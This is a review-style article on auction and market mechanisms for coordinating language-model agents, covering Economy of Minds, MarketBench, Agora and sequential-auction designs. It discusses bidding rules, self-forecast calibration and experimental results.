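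The payments follow the bucket brigade, but each agent bids the same amount in every situation, whereas an agent in the Hayek machine bid more when it expected its actions to leave the world in a better state. If the reading agent extracts revenue for the wrong year, the answering agent still pays it 0.7, then loses that money when the answer is wrong. The reading agent is worse off only if its mistake stops the answering agent from waking up. Judging intermediate results therefore depends largely on the wake-up prompts.

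### Rent, bankruptcy and replacement

When an agent runs out of money during a training task, the system removes it, restores the surviving agents' balances and replays the task without it. Every agent also pays rent at regular intervals, so an agent that never acts eventually goes bankrupt too.

The language model creates new agents by writing slightly altered versions of a rich agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct the failure or try something different, which they call exploration. If the population is still too small, the system adds variations of the original agents.

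In one programming run, an agent kept requesting expensive evaluations of programs whose scores had not improved. Its replacement had instructions to run quick checks first and request an evaluation only if an improvement seemed likely. In a run on scientific questions, the agent that did derivations started with four general instructions. Five generations later, its descendant had eight specific ones, such as comparing the number of independent equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. This family of agents was responsible for nine of the run's eleven successful episodes.

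Qi and colleagues argue that such improvements also shortened the workflow, because an agent that checks its own derivations needs a separate verifier less. One late episode took only three steps, although 14 agents were available. But the trend is weak, since an early success also took three steps and a late one took ten, as many as the longest early success.

### Why newcomers outbid everyone

A new agent has no record to base a bid on. The first time it wakes up, the system sets the agent's permanent bid to the highest bid among the other awake agents plus a small random amount. This guarantees that every agent that ever wakes up gets at least one turn.

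Suppose an answering agent bids 0.70 and is right 80% of the time, so it makes 0.10 per turn on average. A newcomer then bids 0.71. If the newcomer is right only 60% of the time, it loses 0.11 per turn, and with starting wealth of 1 it lasts about nine turns before the older agent takes over. If the newcomer is right 80% of the time, it makes 0.09 per turn and stays. The older agent then gets no turns when both are awake, and rent may bankrupt it even though it is right just as often.

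Each new agent of the same quality can raise the bid a little, until it is close to 0.80, above which an agent would lose money. Qi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the long run, the highest bid among the surviving agents is at most the best agent's expected income per turn, and falls short of it by no more than the largest amount by which a newcomer can raise the bid. Bids can therefore come to reflect value without any agent calculating it.

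The theorem requires the same situation to keep recurring, average incomes to stay constant, and good newcomers to keep appearing. Average incomes are unlikely to stay constant, because each agent's income depends on what the next agent bids, and the population keeps changing. The finance population also had only 30 training tasks, which left little time for bids to climb in small steps.

Testing newcomers this way also hurts performance, because a bad newcomer displaces a good agent until its money runs out. Kwee and colleagues suspected that a similar rule disrupted working chains in their reconstruction of a later Hayek machine. In Economy of Minds, accuracy on the finance questions dipped early in training, then recovered.

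### Results on five kinds of task

The mathematics test used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Agents started as planners, executors and verifiers, and trained on 100 problems ordered from easy to hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was already old by 2026, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. Its mean accuracy was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single complete agent. Qi and colleagues took the 51.9% from officially published results and did not reproduce it, so the test conditions may have differed.

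*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives the 57% without the mean. With another small model, Gemma-2-9B, the headline figures differ much less, at 45.1% for the market and 44.3% for a complete agent.

Three other tasks also have separate figures for the mean and the best run. The finance questions required research in company filings, and the science questions were open-ended research problems. In the programming task, Cloudcast, agents improved a program that sends data between cloud data centres and were scored on the cost of the transfers.

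The comparison methods differed by task. ReAct is a standard method in which one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. GEA evolves a group of complete agents that share their experience. OpenEvolve has a language model revise a program over many rounds to improve it.

| Task | Market, mean | Market, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent: 51.9% |
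| Finance | 52.5% | 65.0% | ReAct: 45.0%; GEA: 50.0% |
| Science | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve: 930 |

The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one question was worth 5 percentage points. The market's average lead over GEA was half a question in finance and a little over one question in science. The best-run figures in science come from picking the best of several checkpoints during training, which favours lucky results.

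The Cloudcast result is stronger. The *Economy of Minds* project page reports an average cost of 673 over three attempts, well below OpenEvolve's 930 and the starting program's roughly 1,035. Qi and colleagues stress that the market ran for only 30 episodes, against 300 iterations for OpenEvolve. But an episode could involve more than 20 actions, so episodes and iterations aren't equal amounts of work.

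The fifth task was to arrange calculations on an AI chip to minimise the energy used multiplied by the time taken. Over 24 calculations, the market averaged 39.3 on this measure, while DOSA, a specialised method that uses no language model, averaged 80.2. A complete agent with the same model as the market reached 43.1, so most of the improvement over DOSA did not require a market. Still, the market repeatedly found an arrangement that engineers already know works well on some of the hardest calculations, although nobody had given it that template.

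None of these comparisons shows whether a market is a good use of computation. At every step, the model may have to read the situation once for each agent to decide whether that agent wakes up. With 14 agents, a three-step solution could take 42 such decisions in addition to the three actions. John reports that the researchers plan to use equal computing budgets to compare larger groups of agents with a stronger model, and with a single model that gets more computation per problem.

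### What the market adds

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested the result on the finance questions:

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation (copying rich agents) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration (repairing failed agents) | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, equivalent to less than one question. Removing exploitation lowered them by 19 points, and removing exploration lowered them by 26.5. Selecting and rewriting agents therefore mattered much more than the bidding.

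Even these larger drops are hard to credit entirely to the market. The population scored 45% before training, so the versions without exploitation or exploration ended up worse than the untrained agents. Bankruptcy probably removed useful agents faster than the remaining mechanism could replace them. If so, part of exploration's contribution is repairing damage that the market itself causes.

Exploration is also the part of the system that most resembles ordinary learning from mistakes, because the language model rewrites a failed agent's prompts using information about the failure. A system without money could do this too, for example by rewriting the prompts of whichever agents took part in the most failures. Wealth may be a better guide to which agents need rewriting, since it divides credit among the steps, but the experiments did not compare it with a simpler measure. GEA is the closest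 to such a control, but it also differs from the market in other ways.

On the mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues changed the size of the payments instead. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them to 40.9%. These effects are small compared with the 13-point gap between the original system's mean and its best run. The order of the training problems may have mattered more, since training from hard to easy ended at about 47%, compared with 57% for easy to hard.

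The control for Cloudcast ran a group of agents repeatedly without evolution and kept the best result, which had a cost of 999. This is good evidence that repetition alone was not enough to match the market. But attempts of this kind are normally independent, while the market's agents continued from the last working program, so some of the market's advantage may come from building on earlier edits.

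After training, the system freezes every prompt and bid and stops all payments. The highest bidder among the agents that wake up still acts, but the fixed bids now serve only as a ranking. A central router using the same wake-up prompts and ranking would make the same choices, except in ties. The market's distinctive role is therefore in training, where it helps determine which agents survive and how they rank.

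The designers also set some of the workflow. They chose the initial roles and tools, and in the science runs they prevented agents with the same role from acting consecutively. Near the end of a Cloudcast episode, only agents that submit the final program could bid.

### A generalist among specialists

Qi and colleagues tested whether an agent that could do everything would win every auction and bankrupt the specialists. For the finance questions, they added an agent with access to all four research tools. The number of these generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each.

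Their explanation is that repeated rewriting improves narrow prompts more than broad ones. The filings agent's prompt gained precise warnings about its common mistakes, such as using figures for the wrong fiscal year or for one division instead of the whole company. The generalist's prompt gained broad advice about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping accounting definitions consistent. This made the generalist more careful at every step, but it did not become the best agent at any of them.

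The test was also fairly easy for the specialists. The generalist ran on the same language model as the specialists and could make only one tool call per turn. Its four tools gave it little advantage at any single step, because a specialist could always take the next step. A generalist built on a much stronger model would be a harder test, and closer to the choice most developers face.

### Are these agents economic actors?

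Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the agents in Economy of Minds are not really economic actors, because they do not adjust their participation to increase their own profit. In the system Gemp and colleagues propose, each agent has a small neural network that learns what a situation is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid. An agent in Economy of Minds cannot change its bid, and the wake-up prompt that has it decide whether to act includes no calculation of what acting would earn.

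The description is accurate, but a market can shape the behaviour of agents that don't pursue profit. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can fill an industry with firms that behave as if they maximised profit, even if none of them knows how. The firms that happen to act profitably survive, and others copy them. The theorem about rising bids is a similar argument for Economy of Minds.

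*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 credits and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 credits, so an agent needed to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 credit. Altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents.

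The agents had no information about the payment rule, their balances or whether their answers were right. Yet over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that punished mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell to 10%.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which the system replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may have improved them by itself. The effect of selection is therefore better measured by the 27-point gap between final accuracy with payments (94%) and without them (67%) than by the whole rise in the market with payments. Economy of Minds has no such control, and its rewriting process is more powerful because it can use information about past failures.

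Selection can thus give agents profitable habits even if none of them seeks profit. It can also change behaviour that the market does not directly reward. The second market never rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so accuracy collapsed along with the token count. A designer who rewards only the final result could likewise get agents with unwanted traits.

The objection still applies where the right bid depends on the task. Suppose an agent's work is worth 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones, and it bids 0.6 on both. On hard questions it will outbid a specialist that bids 0.5, even if the specialist is better. Selection can fix this only by producing a version of the agent whose wake-up prompt screens out hard questions. An agent that set its own bids could bid less on them.

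Fixed bids are also practical only because one designer controls all the agents. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would want to choose when its agents took part and how much they paid. An agent would then need a reasonable estimate of its chance of success and its costs for each task.

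## MarketBench: whether AI agents know enough to bid

In April 2026, Fradkin and Krishnan published MarketBench, a test of whether language models can make such estimates. It is based on a version of Hayek's argument, in which an auction helps only if bidders know something about their own chances that the buyer does not.

### The value of knowing in advance

Fradkin and Krishnan's model has a buyer, a cheap agent and a stronger but more expensive one. Suppose a completed task is worth 10 credits to the buyer. The cheap agent costs 1 credit to run and succeeds half the time, while the strong one costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time. The buyer gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 credits per task by always using the cheap agent, and 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 by always using the strong one. Running both raises the chance of success to 90% if they fail independently, but it costs 4 credits, so the average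 gain is still 5.

Suppose each agent can tell before bidding whether it can solve the task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that would fail doesn't bid, and the cheap agent wins whenever it can do the work.

| Who can solve the task | Chance | Who gets it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 40% | Cheap agent | 9 |
| Only the cheap agent | 10% | Cheap agent | 9 |
| Only the strong agent | 40% | Strong agent | 7 |
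| Neither | 10% | Nobody | 0 |

The average gain is 7.3 credits. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that this market never does worse than the three fixed rules, as long as the task is worth more than either agent costs.

The improvement comes entirely from what the agents know beyond their average success rates. If each knew only its average, the cheap agent would need 1/0.5 = 2 credits per success to break even, and the strong one would need 3/0.8 = 3.75. A buyer who took the lowest bid would always hire the cheap agent and gain 4 credits, while one who also considered the success rates would always hire the strong agent and gain 5, so neither would need an auction.

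The model omits another simple rule: try the cheap agent first and call the strong one only if it fails. This costs 1 credit plus 3 credits half the time, or 2.5 on average, and succeeds 90% of the time, for an average gain of 6.5 credits. It takes longer and requires the buyer to check the first answer, which software tests often make possible. Even perfectly informed bidders gain only 0.8 credits more than this rule, and bad forecasts or the cost of bidding could erase that small advantage.

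It is also unclear how much private information AI models have, because there are only a few frontier models and an operator can test them all. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that a model's chance of success on a particular task is hard to predict even for someone who knows the model well. They add that an agent also includes tools, instructions and data, which its owner may keep private. The second point is stronger, but their experiments could not test it because one operator ran all the agents.

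### Six models predict their own results

The MarketBench tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each project's own tests determine whether a fix works. Before attempting each of 93 tasks, six models read the problem and the test commands, then estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use.

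| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens predicted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

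The models had similar success rates but very different levels of confidence. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. Part of the underestimate may come from the wording of the question, which asked about a single attempt. The models then worked in an environment where they could run tests and revise their code many times. The wording probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.2's error, since that model later used about 87,000 tokens per task in a simpler environment with at most two attempts.

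A badly calibrated forecast can still be useful. If a model solves 70% of the tasks where its forecast is 50%, and 90% of the tasks where its forecast is 70%, the buyer can add 20 points to each forecast. But if the forecasts are about the same for tasks the model solves and tasks it fails, the buyer can't correct them in a way that shows which tasks it will fail.

Fradkin and Krishnan therefore compared each model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives every task the model's average pass rate. Of the six models, only the two Claude models did better than this forecaster, Opus by 6% and Sonnet by 2%. The other four did worse, GPT-5-mini by 31%, so a buyer who knew only their average pass rates would have made better forecasts than they did.

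### How overconfidence wins auctions

An agent that receives a payment for success and owes a penalty for failure breaks even on average if it bids

*bid* = (*token cost* + *penalty* × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is its chance of success. Suppose three agents each succeed 80% of the time, spend 10 cents on tokens and owe $2 if they fail. The one that knows its true chance bids 63 cents. Another thinks its chance is 93% and bids 26 cents, while the third thinks its chance is 63% and bids $1.33. The lowest bid wins, so the overconfident agent gets the job even though it is no better than the others.

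If the winner receives the second-lowest bid, the overconfident agent receives 63 cents and roughly breaks even. But if a second agent is just as overconfident, the winner receives 26 cents and loses an average of 29 cents per job.

Fradkin and Krishnan put the six models' real forecasts into this formula and simulated auctions with one model in each. The model won if its bid was below a random price between zero and $1, and it was paid that price if it solved the task. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%. Gemini made an average profit of 30 cents per task, and GPT-5.2 made less than 1 cent. With perfect forecasts, each would have made about 39 cents. Underconfidence reduced profit too, because GPT-5.2 bid too high to win tasks it could solve.

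### The live test and its reruns

In the live test, the six models bid for 50 of the same tasks. Each stated a price and its chance of success, *p*, and the operator gave it a score:

*score* = *p* × (*value of task* − *price*) − (1 − *p*) × *penalty* − *expected cost*.

The model with the highest score had up to 15 minutes to write a fix, without running tests. If it failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The prices affected which model got the work, but the operator, not the models, paid for all the computation.

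In this test, the market solved 29 tasks and a single model, GPT-5.2, solved 24. The market solved eleven tasks that GPT-5.2 did not, and GPT-5.2 solved six that the market did not. The p-value was 0.3, so a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the two systems were equally good. GPT-5.2 also had to retry its own failures, while the market could bring in another model.

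When GPT-5.2-pro later acted as a central router for the same six models, they solved 27 tasks, against 23 in a rerun of the market. The router assigned tasks after reading their descriptions and summaries of each model's reputation. The market's original advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from the variety of models. Fradkin and Krishnan blame the weak rerun mostly on Gemini, which bid aggressively and won more often but did poor work.

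The router's four-task lead is weak evidence too, since the two market runs differed from each other by six tasks. If every task were a coin toss, two runs of 50 tasks would typically differ by about five. Real runs should vary less, because agents solve some tasks nearly always and others nearly never. But reliably testing a four-task lead, which is eight percentage points, could still take hundreds of tasks.

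The working environment mattered more than how tasks were assigned. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks in the environment that let it run tests. It solved 35 in another environment with twice the time limit, but used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the original market.

### Telling models their own record

Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving each model a short summary of its results on the other 92 tasks. Before one task, for example, they told Claude Opus 4.5 that it had solved 81.5% of the others, had been underconfident by about five points, and had used 2.4 times as many tokens as it predicted.

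The six models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%. Expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual success among forecasts of similar confidence, fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the forecasts were still about 2% worse than predicting the average pass rate for every task. Average profit in the simulated auctions hardly changed, moving from 8.5 to 8.2 cents.

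This result is consistent with the summary mainly having given the models their average performance. The buyer already has that information, since it wrote the summary. An auction needs bidders that can also predict when a particular task will be unusually easy or hard for them.

In a stricter version used in the live market, models were told to start from their past pass rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if there was clear evidence that the task was easier than usual. The market solved 28 tasks, five more than in the rerun but one fewer than in the original market without this help.

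### Correcting the bids in Agora

A buyer can also correct the forecasts itself. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, do this in a system that divides a problem into steps and holds an auction for each one. Every candidate model states its confidence, and a separate program adjusts that number using the model's record on similar questions with known answers. The model with the highest value of

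*bid* = *corrected confidence*^γ − β × *cost*

gets the step. Here β determines how much cost matters, and γ, which is at most 1, can reduce the importance of small differences between high confidences.

Suppose γ is 1 and β is 0.1. Model A has a stated confidence of 90% and a cost of 0.2, while model B has a stated confidence of 70% and a cost of 0.8. Their uncorrected bids are 0.88 and 0.62, so A wins. If A is right only 60% of the time at that stated confidence, the correction lowers its bid to 0.58 and B wins.

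No money changes hands in Agora, so it is close to a central router that asks the models for their opinions. The correction made a large difference to their accuracy as forecasters. For example, it reduced one Grok model's calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023. Zhou and colleagues then compared auctions with raw and corrected confidence against single models and other ways of choosing between the same models:

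| Test | Single model | Best other method | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 45.4% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 54.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

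With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests. On SciCode it only matched a router that picked models at random, and on MathVision it did slightly worse than random. These results are the clearest evidence that a market can hurt performance if its bidders misjudge their own abilities.

The gains from the corrected auction are less clear. AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead over the single model is about one problem. On MMLU-Pro, dividing questions into steps raised the score from 68.1% to 70.0% before any auction took place. Feedback about which answers were right also appears to have raised the final score of 71.9%, since Zhou and colleagues report 70.7% without it. Agora's best result is on SPIQA, probably because one model was much better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it.

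An additional test, MuSiQue, gave every method the same ready-made steps. Agora scored 54.3, an auction using raw confidence scored 51.4, and random choice scored 50.4. A simple router that compared each question with similar past ones scored 54.1 without using any self-assessments from the models. On this test, self-assessments added almost nothing to what the buyer could learn from the models' past results.

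### Do newer models know themselves better?

Later studies also find overconfidence, including in much stronger models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and two small models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. An auction based on these two forecasts would have chosen the cheaper model.

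*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between predicted and actual success, with some agents predicting a 77% success rate and achieving 22%. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, which is mildly encouraging for auctions, where agents bid before doing the work.

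*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on engineering tasks that allowed 4 to 18 hours of work. After each run, the model predicted its score on hidden test cases. All fourteen were too optimistic, by 21 points on average, and their 80% ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time. The forecasts did help to rank a model's eight attempts at a task. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, but picking by score on the test cases the agents could see achieved 50%.

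Experience helps some models, but mostly in the same way MarketBench's summaries did. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. On average, each model could complete half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they went along, mainly because they turned down more contracts. They did not become much better at telling which ones they could complete.

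### Predicting the cost

A bidder also has to estimate its costs, which seems to be hard even when it can inspect the work first. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models inspected the code for 500 software tasks and then predicted their token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

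Much of this uncertainty may be unavoidable. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenCast* that token use can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same task. They trained a separate program to forecast token use. Before a task began, its errors were on average about 2% larger than those of the best alternative method. When the program could update its forecast after each step the agent took, its errors were 28% smaller. The models' own 90% ranges at the start contained the true figure only 53% of the time.

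Models' estimates of running time tend to err in the other direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that three frontier models usually expected to take longer than they did, and that their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. A buyer therefore cannot correct every estimate by assuming that models are optimistic.

Fradkin and Krishnan suggest replacing a single bid with a schedule that gives the chance of success for each possible budget. This could be useful because, in Cole and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra did best when time was short, but Claude Fable 5.2 led by ten points when both had the full time limit. A schedule would let the buyer choose the right model for its deadline, but each model would have to make several good forecasts instead of one.

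### Training better forecasters

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of success during tasks in a simulated household, rewarding it for accurate forecasts. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, which is what a bidder needs to know. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

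Forecasts can also come from a separate program that works for the seller. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, trained one such program for each of eleven language models. Their payment rule also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 credits. Seller A has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 3, so it offers the buyer an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Seller B offers an expected gain of 5. A wins and receives 10 credits if the buyer accepts its answer, but must pay 5 credits, the gain B offered, whether or not the buyer accepts. A's expected profit is 0.9 × 10 − 5 − 3 = 1. Claiming a higher chance of success would not raise what A is paid, and could make it win jobs on which it expects to lose money.

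This auction beat five central routers on all six sets of questions, measured by average quality over a range of costs. It led by three points on a programming test, 1.7 on a mathematics test, and half a point or less on the other four. Its results improved when sellers also used their models' records on similar questions. But Chen and colleagues took those records from the shared training data, which a central router could also have used, so the experiment does not show that sellers have information the buyer lacks.

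Gemp and colleagues cite MarketBench's results as a reason to train agents to bid instead of just asking them what a task is worth.

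## Sequential auctions for multi-step language-model tasks

Gemp and colleagues designed their market for agents that belong to different owners and try to make money. An agent buys a half-finished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. Payments pass backward, as in Holland's bucket brigade, and agents learn from experience how much to bid.

In Chang and colleagues' earlier market, second-price auctions conserved money only if every agent had a clone. Gemp and colleagues object that no owner would accept this condition. An agent that competes with its own clone pays exactly what the task is worth to it, so it makes no profit and has no reason to take part. Owners also try to stop competitors from copying their models. The new market therefore has agents that can do similar work but differ in costs, prompts or data.

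### Buying and reselling a task

An agent that wins an auction earns

*profit* = *reward* + *resale price* − *purchase price* − *cost of the work*.

Only the agent that finishes the task receives a reward, and it has nothing left to resell. If an agent buys a draft for 60 cents, spends 5 cents improving it and sells it for 80 cents, it makes 15 cents. If nobody wants the improved draft, the agent loses 65 cents. The draft's value to an agent therefore depends on what it expects the next agent to bid.

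Gemp and colleagues compared the same three payment rules as Chang and colleagues. If the two highest bids are 80 and 70 cents, the payments are:

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| First-price | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Bids would tend to be lower under the first-price rule, because of bid shading.

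### Why a lone buyer stops the chain

The first test was a simulated translation market, without language models. Each agent could translate from one particular language into another at a fixed cost, and a text that reached its target language earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents in total. The cheapest route from French to Korean went through Spanish and then English and cost 4 cents.

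With only one translator for each pair of languages, the market collapsed, even though the finished translation was worth 25 times what it cost to produce. The last step, from English to Korean, costs 2 cents. The English text is worth 98 cents to the translator doing that step, but a translator with no rival can win it with a bid close to zero. The Spanish-to-English translator has then spent a cent on work that sells for almost nothing, and it eventually goes bankrupt. After that nobody buys Spanish text, so the French-to-Spanish translator fails too.

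The second-price rule kept the chain going, but only with large subsidies. The lone buyer of Spanish text bid about 88 cents and paid nothing, so the platform had to pay the seller the full 88 cents. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller received nothing.

Gemp and colleagues then added rival translators whose costs were up to 50% above or below the original ones. Suppose a second agent can translate English into Korean for 2.4 cents. It can afford to bid up to 97.6 cents for the English text, so the first agent has to bid slightly more and keeps at most 0.4 cents. The seller of the English text now gets nearly its full value and can bid high for the Spanish text. With enough rivals at every step, the market settled on the 4-cent route without subsidies.

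The collapse depends partly on agents considering only the current step, which Gemp and colleagues list as a limitation. The Korean translator loses a profitable business when its suppliers fail, so a far-sighted owner would pay them a few cents more to keep them going. But the owner would have to know that they were in trouble, and every other lone buyer along the chain would have to know the same about its own suppliers.

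### How the agents learn to bid

The language models themselves never change. Each agent's small neural network sets a bid by multiplying its estimate of the task's value by a shading factor between 0 and 1. An agent that expects to resell a task for 60 cents after 5 cents of work values it at 55 cents. With a factor of 0.8, it bids 44 cents and expects to make 11 cents.

An agent improves its value estimate whenever it wins, because it then finds out what the next agent pays. Shading is harder to learn, since an agent knows only whether it won or lost. Gemp and colleagues tried four methods.

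The most successful method, Mirror Descent, lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss. With a step size of 0.1, a factor of 0.8 would fall to 0.72 after a win or rise to 0.88 after a loss. The steps are larger when the agent's estimate of the task's value is less certain.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, instead compares each profit with the agent's recent average, which causes trouble when competition increases. Suppose an agent has been making 10 cents per auction and its rivals start to bid more. It bids higher, wins and makes 4 cents. That is the best it can now do, but PPO treats it as a failure because it is below the average. Gemp and colleagues think this is why PPO agents ended up bidding too little. The explanation seems incomplete, since a low bid that loses earns nothing and scores even worse.

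The other two methods estimate how likely each factor is to win. Thompson sampling bids at a random guess of the winning threshold, so an agent with a perfectly centred estimate still loses half its auctions. The "Bayes-optimal" method chooses the factor with the highest expected profit, which can make it bid too low for too long. Its estimates already predict that low bids will lose, so each loss seems to confirm them, and it stops trying higher bids. Both methods did poorly in the translation market with two agents per step, but succeeded with four.

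To bid on a text task, agents need its current state expressed as numbers. In the experiments with language models, a central model called the assessor reads the task at every step and rates how useful each agent would be next. On the two question-answering tests, the ratings run from 0 to 10, and each agent's "network" is little more than a lookup table with an entry for each rating. Gemp and colleagues built the tables so that a higher rating never lowers the agent's estimate of the task's value.

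### Two markets for answering questions

News Market is a research task built on invented facts, so models cannot answer from memory. Gemp and colleagues generated 1,000 fictional controversies and divided the documents about them among four publishers: an encyclopedia, technical journals, news media and social media. Two agents competed to search each publisher's documents. One wrote narrow queries with specific names, and the other wrote broader ones. Sales agents combined the results into an answer.

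One question asks for a risk figure from a technical study of a company that a particular social-media user had criticized. The user's post names the chief executive, a news article links the executive to the company and the study, and the study gives the figure, 22%. In principle, finding the answer takes three searches, but the post also mentions a 22% failure rate, so an agent could guess the answer after one search.

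HotpotQA uses real questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. Ten agents each had one paragraph and could extract facts from it, and three others could answer the question. An answering agent ended the process when it outbid the extractors.

All the market's agents used Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a small model. Gemp and colleagues compared them with single agents that planned their own searches and used either the same model or the larger Gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The costs include the assessor.

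| Method | News Market | Cost per 1,000 tasks | HotpotQA | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | $0.35 | 84.8% | $0.42 |
| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | $10.60 | 91.2% | $16.77 |
| Market, Mirror Descent | 73.4% | $1.02 | 85.0% | $3.44 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | $0.53 | 58.0% | $2.92 |

On News Market, the best version of the market came within about five points of the larger model at a tenth of the cost. But the market cost nearly three times as much as the single small agent, and the assessor accounted for almost half of the market's cost.

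The HotpotQA result is much less favourable. The market was about as accurate as the single small agent and cost eight times as much. The agents cost only $0.19 per 1,000 tasks, but the assessor added about $3.25, probably because it had to rate thirteen agents at every step. In the market, no extractor could see another's paragraph, whereas the single agent could open any of the ten. If the paragraphs belonged to companies that wanted to keep them private, the market might be worth the extra cost, but an owner with access to all ten would have no reason to use it.

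### Training or trading?

The market's success rates come from the last 100 tasks of training, after its agents had learned from many earlier tasks. The single agents had no such training and worked from fixed instructions. The 25-point lead on News Market therefore reflects the combined effect of training, specialised agents, an assessor and an auction.

The assessor may account for much of it. Its instructions on News Market describe most of the workflow. While important facts are missing, it must rate a sales agent 0 or 1 and give high ratings to the publishers that might have them. Once the facts are complete, it should rate the sales agent 8 to 10. If every agent had learned the same lookup table, the agent with the highest rating would always win, and the auction would amount to a central router.

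The auction can add differences between the tables. The search engine in News Market tripled a document's score when a query contained a matching name or number, so agents that wrote specific queries found the right document more often. Their results sold for more, and they learned to bid more, although nobody had told the assessor about this feature. But a router could learn the same thing by recording which agents' searches had led to correct answers. Gemp and colleagues did not test a trained router with the same assessor, a comparison that would show whether the bidding matters.

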